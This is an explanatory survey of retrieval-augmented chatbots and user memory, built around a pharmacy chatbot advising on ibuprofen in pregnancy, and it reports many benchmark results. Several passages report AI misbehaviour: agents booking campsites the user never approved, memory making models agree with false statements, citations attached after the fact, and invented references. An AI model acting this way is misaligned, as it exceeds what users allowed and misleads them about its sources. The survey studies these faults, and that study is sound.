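The pharmacy's records have a few fixed fields. Many chatbots also keep a memory, a searchable store of facts and episodes from a user's earlier conversations. *Learning User-Aware Recall* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese technology company Baidu that builds such a memory in three stages. First, a language model extracts single facts from each conversation, such as "the user is pregnant and due in March", and labels each as past, present or future, objective or subjective, and certain or speculative. The system then groups facts with similar embeddings, and the model summarizes each group, for example as a timeline. Finally, the model condenses the summaries into a profile of three to five sentences about the user's lasting traits, interests and relationships.

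When a question arrives, the system rewrites it and searches the facts and the summaries separately. It scores each fact e by

score(e) = λ · cos(q′, e) + (1 − λ) · cos(p, e) + b

Here q′, p and e are the embeddings of the rewritten question, the profile and the fact. The cosine, cos, measures how similar two embeddings are, with a maximum of 1. The weight λ is 0.8, so the question counts four times as much as the profile. The bonus b is 0.05 for each of the three labels that matches the question's.

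Suppose the pharmacy user's memory contains "is pregnant and due in March" and "bought a back support in 2024". The question about back pain might have a similarity of 0.40 to the pregnancy and 0.55 to the back support, while the profile might have similarities of 0.70 and 0.30 to them. The first two terms then give the pregnancy 0.46 and the back support 0.50. If the question is about the present, the pregnancy matches on all three labels and the back support on two, so the totals are 0.61 and 0.60. Removing either the profile or the labels would rank the back support first.

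That calculation assumes that the profile mentions the pregnancy, but Jiang and colleagues ask for stable traits in their prompt. A profile written from that prompt could easily omit a pregnancy because it is temporary, although the fact would remain in the store.

The system then gives the model the profile, up to 25 facts and up to seven summaries. Jiang and colleagues also trained the rewriter. It produced eight rewrites for each training question, and training favored those that did better than the others at finding the right parts of the conversation and producing the right answer, with the first counting more.

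The system was tested on LoCoMo, a set of ten very long conversations with questions about them. With GPT-4o writing the answers, and before the rewriter was trained, it scored 48.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 40.9 for the best earlier system. On LongMemEval-S, another test of long chat histories, the new system answered 81.5% of questions correctly, compared with 75.9% for the best earlier system.

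The profile accounts for only a small part of this. In a version with a smaller model and a trained rewriter, removing the profile lowered the LoCoMo score from 43.2 to 40.8, while removing the individual facts lowered it to 34.3. Removing the profile also took it out of the prompt, so the drop doesn't isolate the profile's effect on ranking. Jiang and colleagues found that the profile helped the search recover more of the relevant facts when the search returned many results, but made little difference when it returned few.

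In one example, the question was about a tournament that a user had held to raise money for a dog shelter. With facts and summaries alone, the model named the wrong cause. Adding the profile changed the answer to "To raise money for charity", which is true but vague. The model identified the dog shelter only with the trained rewriter. A profile can point the search toward a user's general interests, but it doesn't help much to distinguish one event from another.

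### Does personal retrieval make answers more relevant?

Early evidence came from tasks that reward imitating the user. LaMP's tasks include predicting which of two papers a researcher would cite and writing the subject line for a user's email. Retrieving from the user's own past papers or emails improved results by an average of 12.2% with an off-the-shelf model and 23.5% with a model trained for the tasks. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) reports an average gain of 15.3% over no personalization on the same tasks when the retriever is trained as well. For longer texts, *LongLaMP* (2024) reports an average gain of 30.2% in word overlap.

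Some of these gains come from seeing an example of the task rather than from information about the user. For email subjects, the LaMP score rose from 0.379 without retrieval to 0.586 with the best match from the user's own emails. But a random entry from any user's profile raised it to 0.473, nearly half of the improvement.

Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *LaMP-QA*, moved from imitation to answering questions. They took questions from the forum site Stack Exchange, where people post a short title and then explain what they want to know. The model saw only the title and the user's earlier posts. A second model judged how well the answer covered the points in the hidden explanation, on a scale that they converted to run from 0 to 1. The average scores were:

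| What the model received | Gemma 2 (9B) | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.327 | 0.468 |
| Question and a random user's posts | 0.281 | 0.374 |
| Question and the asker's posts | 0.400 | 0.471 |
| The asker's posts and a plan | 0.457 | 0.534 |

The plan, written by a model trained for that purpose, lists points the user probably wants covered. The asker's posts barely improved GPT-4o mini's answers until it also had a plan, and they made its answers slightly worse on questions about lifestyle and personal development. Using another person's posts clearly made both models' answers worse. A pharmacy chatbot would probably do better with no customer record than with the wrong customer's record.

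The results without a plan were probably weak partly because the search used the question itself as the query. The pharmacy's user asks about back pain, and that question doesn't resemble an earlier message about a due date. In *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context*, Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani (2026) trained a model to infer what information about the user it needs and search for that instead. With their method, PR², the model alternates between reasoning and searching the user's profile before it answers. When asked how many papers a postdoc should publish, the model searched for the user's field and institution. It found an old question about jobs for mathematics PhDs, inferred that the field was mathematics, and suggested one to two papers a year. It found no institution and said that norms vary.

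During training, the model wrote several answers to each question, and the same kind of judge as in LaMP-QA scored them. Amirizaniani and colleagues also scored an answer written without the profile, so that the model would learn to search only when this helped. They give the training signal for answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r₀ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the answer's score, r₀ is the score without the profile, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the personalized scores. The formula is odd, because r₀ is the same for every answer in the group and so doesn't affect which one comes out ahead. It lowers all the signals together, and their average is never above zero. The comparison still seems to have helped in practice, since leaving it out reduced the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.526 to 0.474.

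That score of 0.526 was 12% above the best competing method, and the gains for two smaller models were 8.8% and 9.8%. Plain retrieval from the profile again did little, raising the Qwen model's score from 0.378 to 0.393 and slightly lowering that of a Gemma model. PR² clearly beat plain retrieval, but the size of its lead is less certain. The judge was the same Qwen model in training and in testing, so PR² may have partly learned what that judge scores highly.

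The pharmacy needs a system that finds outside documents that fit the user, which none of these tests requires. *ColaBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 349 tasks on health and daily living, ten invented users and 13,033 documents. In one task, a user asks whether she qualifies for a grant that pays for a break from caring for a relative. The rules require the relative to live with the applicant, but the user had mentioned living alone in a conversation about preparing meals. A memory search for "grant" or "caring" could miss that remark, so the system may have to read the rule before it can tell which memory is relevant.

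Zhang and colleagues' own method gives the model a summary of the user's circumstances before it writes the first query. It also links each memory to related documents in advance, and adds the documents linked to matching memories to the search results. For instance, when a memory of the pregnancy matches, the method could also retrieve the NHS advice linked to it. The method reached 86.3% accuracy, against 79.9% for a system that used the same memories but searched them separately from the documents. It led by 9.4 points on tasks that needed several facts about the user and by 5.0 points on tasks that needed one. This is the most direct evidence so far that personal facts can improve the choice of documents, though the users are synthetic and Zhang and colleagues designed both the test and the winning method. The system still made some errors because it relied on unsupported assumptions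 about the user or misapplied a rule it had found.

Real conversations may be harder. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real long-term chats, models were about as accurate at identifying the user's state as random guessing among four options, and no memory system solved the problem.

### Outdated facts

People rarely say when an old fact about them is no longer true. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who says that he cycles to work and, months later, that he has broken his leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it changes the right answer to a request for a commuting plan. A search for "commute" would find the old message and might miss the new one.

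Their test has 400 such cases, each with three questions. The first is whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes that it does, as in "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" The third is an ordinary request, such as a plan for the week's commute. The best model got 55.2% right overall, and models often found the new information but failed to act on it. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among those tested, so the best score may now be higher.

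How systems update memories can make this worse. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) includes an update prompt, modeled on deployed systems, that tells the model to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicts them. A message about a broken leg doesn't directly contradict an entry about cycling to work, so the old entry stays. At the pharmacy, "my son is three weeks old" should mark the pregnancy as over in the user's record and bring up the advice on breastfeeding, during which ibuprofen can often be used if needed.

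Preferring the newest entry only partly helps. In *StaleBench* (2026), rules based on dates usually put the current fact first but left older, contradictory facts further down the list. Two systems with the same top result for every question could still differ by at least 29.5 points in answer accuracy when the model couldn't see the dates. Jiang and colleagues' system also has trouble with changed facts. It correctly answered 80.8% of the LongMemEval-S questions about them, compared with 92.3% for an older system called LightMem.

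### Wrong inferences and misplaced details

A memory can be wrong from the start. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a user who ignored an assistant's suggestion and asked about a passport instead. The memory system recorded the suggestion as the user's own preference. In another case, an assistant offered to book campsites automatically, and the user never agreed. When the memory contained only the offer, all three agents tested went ahead with the booking.

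Systems also confuse the user with other people. *Reglos* (2026) includes 522 questions about a preference that belonged to someone else, such as a friend or relative. The best memory system answered 35.4% of them correctly, and the others no more than 20.5%. Systems also often failed to forget something when asked, and one widely used system answered only 11.8% of the questions on forgetting correctly.

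Even a true, current fact about the user can be irrelevant to the question. If the pharmacy's user asks when the shop closes, the answer shouldn't mention her pregnancy. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 questions about 20 users to test for three faults: bringing up irrelevant personal details, agreeing with the user too readily, and giving nearly the same answer to different questions. Adding memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%, depending on the model and the memory system.

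Part of that drop is inevitable, because a model without memory has no personal details to misuse, so the differences between memory systems are more informative. On questions unrelated to anything in the user's history, such as how HTTP differs from HTTPS, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with plain retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system. Hu and colleagues found that the systems returned memories even when none was relevant, and that the models gave those memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Memory also made models more likely to agree with false statements, and *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports a similar effect.

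A minimum similarity score would remove many irrelevant memories, but not those retrieved for questions that only look personal. The memories MemU retrieved for these questions had an average similarity of around 80% to the question, so a cutoff would let them through. Hu and colleagues also tried having the model check or condense the memories before answering. The stronger methods improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20% but lowered LoCoMo scores by up to 8.5%. The gentler ones kept LoCoMo scores stable and improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%.

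Training a model to skip the profile when it doesn't help, as PR² does, might avoid this trade-off. The published results can't show whether it does, because when Salemi and Zamani built LaMP-QA, they removed questions that didn't need personalization.

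## How is the model held to the documents it is given?

A retrieved passage influences the model's answer but doesn't guarantee that the answer will follow it. A language model writes one token at a time, each time computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary from its parameters, the prompt and the answer so far. Adding the leaflet to the pharmacy chatbot's prompt makes "avoid" more likely after "At 24 weeks, you should", but other words remain possible. The training data probably included many pages that recommend ibuprofen for back pain, and those still affect the probabilities.

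Builders can hold the model to the documents in several ways. The mildest is to add a sentence to the prompt, and the strictest is to show users only text that a person has approved.

### When a document contradicts stored knowledge

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two early experiments on such conflicts that gave very different results. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept to their stored answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages that supported the wrong answer throughout, and models adopted it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the rest of the passage, which still points to the original answer when only the name is swapped.

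Jeripity Venkata then put 450 factual questions, many of them about films, to five newer models, with one false sentence in front of each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the false answer 97.6% to 99.1% of the time. When they had answered the question earlier in the conversation, Claude switched to the false answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%, and both rates were about 71% for the best-known facts. At the pharmacy, if the chatbot has already told the user that ibuprofen is fine for back pain, the pregnancy warning could have to override that answer as well as the training data.

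The prompt's instruction made a bigger difference than anything else in these tests. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time when the prompt began "Based ONLY on the following document". When the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge instead, the three closed models followed the false sentence between 6% and 12% of the time, and the two open models did so 51% and 71% of the time.

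A similar instruction was less effective when the passages were absurd. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used passages that ranged from agreeing with a model's stored knowledge to being absurd, such as one that attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. The prompt told the models to rely only on the passage, but GPT-5.2 still scored about 31 points lower with the absurd passages than with those that matched its stored knowledge, the largest drop among six models. Medicine leaflets are rarely absurd, so the loss should usually be smaller, but advice that reverses a long-standing recommendation may cause the same problem.

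A passage's position in the context also affects how much it influences the answer. *RAG-Stress* (2026) tested fifteen models on questions that they had answered correctly without documents. A passage edited to support a wrong answer changed the most answers when it came at the end of the context, fewer at the beginning and the fewest in the middle. A pharmacy's chatbot could therefore be given the pregnancy warning last. Local advice may also need to go last. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that models trained mostly on US medical text may default to US conventions, and supplying local guidance doesn't always correct this.

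### Instructions and citations

A one-sentence instruction to use only the documents can greatly reduce unsupported claims. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, used questions that the supplied material covered only in part. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. With it, these rates fell to zero and 6%. Llama 3.1 8B also became too cautious, and withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

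Models do not always keep to the documents they are given. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested several older models with a prompt to answer programming questions from textbook passages. In the median answer, only 22% to 40% of the clauses matched the textbook, depending on the model. The prompt did not tell the models to use only the passages, which may partly explain the low match. Newer models still add material of their own. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 public test of document summaries, the latest Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic models had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

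Builders can also require citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to use only the numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one passage number, and reply "I don't know" if the passages are insufficient. The user can then open the source, and software can reject any sentence without a number. The model can still write an unsupported sentence and add a number to it.

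Some systems instead add citations after the model has written its answer, using a separate search for passages that match each sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that such citations can't reflect how the model arrived at the answer. A model that writes citations along with its answer might do better, but that isn't guaranteed.

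### Why a correct citation may not show where the answer came from

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot writes that ibuprofen is best avoided from 20 weeks of pregnancy and correctly cites the leaflet, which contains that advice. The model may still have produced the sentence from stored knowledge and then attached a passage that agreed with it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and had a causal influence on it. A user who only wants to check the advice may not care about the difference, but it matters to the pharmacy when the advice changes, because the chatbot might keep giving the old advice and cite the new leaflet for it.

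To test for this, Wallat and colleagues took a few words from an answer by Command R+, a model designed for RAG, and added them to a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited. They then asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases. When they added the words to a random passage instead, the model cited it in 12% of cases.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, although the article was still available. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. They counted a case only if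 the sentence making the original claim cited the altered passage, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 57%. Three search agents built by training the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan also found a flaw in part of Wallat and colleagues' design. Wallat and colleagues had reported a rate of 55% for words added to passages that the model already cited for something else. In Khan and Bhuyan's version of that test, the model cited such passages every time even with no words added, because they had chosen passages that it cited. A high rate in this test is therefore not evidence of post-rationalization.

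Moving a citation by planting words shows that the model matches citations by surface wording, but not that the answer came from stored knowledge. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for stored knowledge more directly. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it everywhere in the passages and their titles, and asked the question again. If the answer still contained the original number, it had come from stored knowledge.

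The smallest of six open models drew 1.2% of its claims from stored knowledge, and Llama-3.1-8B drew 15.7%. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose with model size, to 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. The rate also depended on how far the date had been changed. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the new date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The four largest models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the claims that came from stored knowledge, about as often as to other claims.

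These figures cover only cases where the model answered from stored knowledge despite a contradicting passage. When the two agree, as they usually do, the answer looks the same whichever one it came from. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), a study of medical answers, hints at how much stored knowledge contributes. It found that 97.1% of GPT-4o's statements that cited a relevant passage were factual, as were 95.2% of those that cited an irrelevant one. Most of the factual statements that cited irrelevant passages presumably came from what the model had learned in training.

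A pharmacy can run the same test on its own chatbot. In a test copy of the corpus, it could change "20 weeks" to "16 weeks" wherever the advice appears, then ask the chatbot at which week of pregnancy to start avoiding ibuprofen. If the chatbot still answers "20 weeks" and cites the leaflet, it isn't relying on the leaflet.

### Training and decoding

A builder who controls the model can train it as well as prompt it. *Self-RAG* (2023) trains a model to grade its own work as it writes. The model adds special marks to its text that indicate whether to search, whether a retrieved passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the statement fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the answer is. The system can then generate several versions of a sentence and prefer one that the model has marked as fully supported. The weakness is that the same network writes and grades the sentence, so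 an error in its stored knowledge can affect both the sentence and its grade.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, change how the system picks each token. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice at every step, once with the passages and once without. If c is the retrieved text, x the question, y₍<t₎ the answer so far and yₜ the next token, then

p(yₜ) = softmax[ (1 + α) · logit(yₜ | c, x, y₍<t₎) − α · logit(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ]

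A logit is the model's raw score for a token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. α controls the strength of the effect, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Equivalently, one can take each token's probability with the passages, multiply it by (probability with the passages / probability without them)^α, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the pharmacy's answer so far is "At 24 weeks, you" and the next word is either "can" or "shouldn't". Without the leaflet, the model gives "can" a probability of 80% and "shouldn't" 20%. With the leaflet, it gives each 50%. The method raises the probability of "shouldn't" further, to 67% when α is 0.5 and 80% when α is 1.

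In tests on summarization, context-aware decoding improved the factuality scores of LLaMA, an open model, by 14.3% without extra training. It was especially effective when the text contradicted the model's stored knowledge. Running the model a second time takes more computation, and the method needs token scores that closed models often don't expose. It also gives more weight to whatever the retriever found, whether a leaflet is current or outdated.

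Researchers have also tried adjusting the parts of the network that seem to favor either the context or stored knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research that found these parts can switch roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly, so this method looks unreliable.

### Checking each claim

A system can also check the answer before the user sees it. It splits the answer into separate claims and looks for a passage that entails each one, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. It then deletes, corrects or withholds any claim that fails this check.

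*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) gives a formal standard for judging whether a source supports a statement, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to the source, ..." followed by the statement. The reader has to interpret the statement in context. For example, a reader can't judge "It's usually fine" without first working out what "it" is and for whom it is fine.

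Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has retrieved the leaflet's warning and the NHS advice on ibuprofen in pregnancy, and drafts this answer: "At 24 weeks, avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor prescribes it, although up to three days is usually fine. Paracetamol is usually the best choice. You can take two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day." It contains four claims:

| Claim | Evidence in the passages | Result | Action |
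|---|---|---|---|
| At 24 weeks, avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor prescribes it | The leaflet's warning, which applies from 20 weeks | Supported | Keep |
| At 24 weeks, up to three days of ibuprofen is usually fine | The same warning | Contradicted | Delete |
| Paracetamol is usually the best choice in pregnancy | The NHS advice | Supported | Keep |
| The dose of paracetamol is two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day | None | Not mentioned | Check the paracetamol leaflet, or delete |

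The groundedness of an answer is the share of its claims that the passages support:

groundedness = supported claims / all claims = 2 / 4 = 0.5

Splitting the first sentence matters because a check of the whole sentence might find the warning in the leaflet and pass the dangerous exception too. If too little remains after the check to answer the question, the system should withhold the answer and refer the user to a pharmacist.

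The score counts the three-day exception and the paracetamol dose as equally bad, although the dose is ordinary adult advice and the exception could do harm. It also ignores omissions. The answer "Adults can take ibuprofen for back pain" would score 1 if a passage contained that sentence, whatever it left out. The result also depends on what the checker may use as evidence. *HalluScan* (2026) computes the same fraction but lets the checker use general knowledge as well as the documents. The dose could then count as supported, which would raise the score to 0.75.

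*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared ways of repairing an answer. The answers came from *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 in which people had marked the unsupported words. A detector flagged 916 answers, which the system split into 7,926 claims. A second model estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and the system sent any claim below 0.5 for repair.

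One claim was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both facts. Replacing it with text from the source gave "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting it gave "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacement worked less well in a restaurant description, where the system replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a source sentence about the menu.

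Deletion kept 64.3% of the original text on average, and rewriting kept 80.1%. When one model was used as the judge, deletion reduced the share of answers with unsupported content by 39 percentage points and rewriting reduced it by 28. With a stricter judge, the reductions were only 4 and 2 points, so the ranking of the two methods is more reliable than the size of the reductions.

The repairs also damaged good text. The checking model caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. The detector flagged 176 answers in which people found nothing wrong, and the system edited 83.5% of them. At the pharmacy, a checker that failed to connect "24 weeks" with "from 20 weeks" could delete the warning.

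### How accurate are the checkers?

The RAGTruth dataset let researchers test checkers on errors that models had made naturally. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 29.6% of the responses in the dataset's question-answering part contained unsupported text, ranging from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. The RAGTruth team found that a fairly small model trained on this data could compete with GPT-4 as a checker.

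The main current benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines RAGTruth with ten other datasets and has 29,320 test claims. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing scores 50. In April, a one-billion-parameter checker in *ThinknCheck* (2026) scored 78.1, against 75.9 for GPT-4o. By November the best published average was about 79.5, and Hobbs and Hinson matched it with a system that combines three models. Their company sells the system, but they released its verdict on every claim so that others can check the score.

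On average, the system accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. If a chatbot made 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported, the system would catch about 8 of the 10. It would also wrongly flag about 16 of the other 90, so about two out of three flags would be wrong. One of the three models, used alone, accepted more supported claims (89.1%) but caught only 66.6% of unsupported ones. A pharmacy might prefer the full system for checking advice about drugs and the single model for checking opening hours.

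Long documents are harder to check. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested six detectors on answers based on passages of up to 94,000 characters. The best detector, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.69 overall and 0.62 on passages longer than 5,000 characters. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right, and its maximum is 1. Newer models may do better. Individual human annotators were right only about 77% of the time. On an older test with deliberately planted errors, a trained detector scored 0.996, so a high score on planted errors is weak evidence that a detector will catch real ones.

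Checkers can also miss a changed number, which is a serious fault in a pharmacy. When Abbas and colleagues ran entailment models on the claims from their experiment, the models did no better than chance at distinguishing claims that came from stored knowledge from those that came from the passages. The entailment models failed to detect that the dates differed. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the result to language models choosing citations that agree with what they have written, but this can't explain it, because the edited passages contradicted every claim that came from stored knowledge. When a passage does agree with stored knowledge, as it often does in ordinary use, even a perfect support check couldn't show which of the two a claim came from. Hobbs and Hinson added a separate rule that compares numbers, but it rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones.

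A checker's verdicts also depend on the text it is given. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), the checker first received shortened passages, and 57 of its 132 verdicts changed when it received the full text. A checker's own stored knowledge can interfere too. Sun and colleagues describe a case where GPT-4o judged whether a response matched a reference answer that toothache can be treated at home. The response did match, but GPT-4o marked it as incorrect because it also repeated dangerous advice from the passage, such as putting motor oil on the tooth. Such a verdict is a poor measure of whether an answer follows its source, though people might welcome it as a safety check.

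### Showing only approved text

The strictest method is to have the model choose a passage and the software display the approved text word for word, instead of letting the model write the answer. Sun and colleagues found that models could copy a sentence from a passage almost as well when the passage contradicted their stored knowledge. Having the model output only the passage's number is safer still, because the software then fetches the stored text and the model cannot alter it.

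This rules out invented doses and reworded warnings, but the chatbot can no longer combine two leaflets or explain what "from 20 weeks" means for someone at 24 weeks. It can also choose the wrong passage, such as approved advice on back pain that doesn't mention pregnancy. A practical compromise is to use approved wording for high-risk subjects, such as medicines in pregnancy, and let the model write the rest. For the high-risk subjects, a rule selects the passage based on the drug and the user's record.

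## How much does retrieval improve factual accuracy?

Retrieval improves accuracy most when the model can't answer correctly on its own and the search finds a passage that contains the answer. The gain shrinks when either condition isn't met, and a strong model can do worse with retrieved documents than without them.

### The same model with and without documents

In an early study from 2021, Shuster and colleagues compared chatbots with and without retrieval. Researchers from their lab rated samples of 100 replies in conversations about unfamiliar topics, and counted a reply as a hallucination if any part of it was factually wrong. Without retrieval, BART-Large, a model with 400 million parameters, hallucinated in 68.2% of its replies. The best version with retrieval, which read five passages, hallucinated in 7.9%. That is a relative drop of 88%, but their headline figure of "over 60%" probably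 refers to the difference of 60 percentage points.

In a conversation about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART wrote that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. Two versions with retrieval gave the right year, 1977. One of them also called him the current manager of Monaco, which had been true when the researchers downloaded their copy of Wikipedia but no longer was.

Adding more passages made the replies less accurate. When the best version used 25 passages instead of five, its hallucination rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8%. A second design's rate rose from 17.0% to 21.5%, but its replies shared more words with human-written ones, so a developer who measured only word overlap would have picked the less accurate setting.

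Shuster and colleagues also measured how many words a reply shared with the passage that the human speaker had used. BART scored 17.7 without retrieval, 26.0 with retrieved passages and 61.2 when given the human speaker's passage. Retrieval therefore produced only about a fifth of the gain that the human speaker's passage did, though other passages could have been just as useful to a reader.

BART is tiny by current standards. More recent figures come from Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, a study mainly of harmful questions. To check that their five small open models could use documents at all, they gave them 1,000 harmless questions from a benchmark called MIRAGE. MIRAGE supplies the passages itself, so the results don't depend on a retriever. The percentages of correct answers were:

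| Model | No documents | Passage with the answer | Mixed passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.3 | 90.1 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 87.8 | 20.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.2 | 84.4 | 28.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.6 | 91.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.6 | 82.4 | 24.1 |

The scores in the last column don't show how much irrelevant passages confuse the models, because the mixed sets also limit how much evidence is present. If Gemma answered 90.1% of questions correctly with the evidence and 5.3% without it, and about 29% of the mixed sets contained the evidence it needed, it would score 30.2% with no confusion at all. The first two columns are easier to interpret. The models knew almost none of the answers without retrieval, so the gains are close to the largest that retrieval could produce.

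Even the largest models lack knowledge of recent news, because the events happened after their training. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. Each question asked about a detail in a BBC story from the same day, in one of six languages. The chatbots scored 89% to 97% with web search and 51% to 61% without it.

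Guessing among the five options would score 20%, so the chatbots must have inferred many answers from background knowledge and the wording of the options. On one later day, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the options. Average accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 71% without them. The lower figure is probably closer to what a user would get.

### Why retrieval can make medical answers worse

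Training gives models a lot of medical knowledge, so retrieval has less to add in medicine and can do more damage. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, eighteen medical experts examined how GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients and half resembled US medical licensing exam questions. The researchers listed 1,924 facts that adequate answers needed to include, and the experts checked whether each appeared in the retrieved passages, the passages the model cited, and the answer.

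The retriever often failed to find the evidence. Of the top 16 passages for each question, only 21.8% contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of questions none did. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the required facts. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of that material in its answer.

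The models also selected poorly from what the retriever found. Fewer than half of the passages they cited were relevant. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it had received, and Llama cited 27.4%. Some references, 11.1% of GPT-4o's and 34.5% of Llama's, matched no retrieved passage. The researchers checked a sample of these unmatched references and couldn't confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed.

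A model can also misuse a passage it has found and cited. GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used this dose, but the study measured how the body processes the drug and did not address which dose was safe.

Retrieval made both models' answers slightly worse overall. The share of GPT-4o's answers that experts rated as factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The experts agreed only moderately about factuality, so these differences are uncertain. The results for omissions are more revealing. This table gives the percentage of required facts that appeared in the answers, first without retrieval and then with it:

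| What happened to the evidence for the fact | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 → 66.8 | 51.9 → 57.1 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 → 58.8 | 52.0 → 50.7 |
| Not retrieved | 58.1 → 56.4 | 46.7 → 39.4 |

When the passages lacked a fact, the models sometimes left it out, even if they had included it when answering without retrieval. This is a serious risk for the pharmacy. A model with no documents might well mention that people should avoid ibuprofen in late pregnancy, because that advice is widely published. If the same model receives five passages about back pain in adults, it may stick to them and leave out the warning.

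The researchers then tried to repair the system. They had the model reason about the question first and used that reasoning to search, and they trained a filter on the experts' judgments to remove irrelevant passages. They tested this on 2,374 questions from medical benchmarks and 1,278 clinical cases published in the medical journal JAMA. The changes in accuracy compared with no retrieval, in percentage points, were:

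| Model | Benchmarks, basic retrieval | Benchmarks, improved retrieval | JAMA cases, basic retrieval | JAMA cases, improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The improved system beat basic retrieval every time, but its advantage over no retrieval was smaller for stronger models. For GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, basic retrieval clearly lowered accuracy, and the improved system did about as well as no retrieval. This is probably because GPT-5.4 had already learned most of what the documents contained, so relevant passages added little while irrelevant ones could still cause errors.

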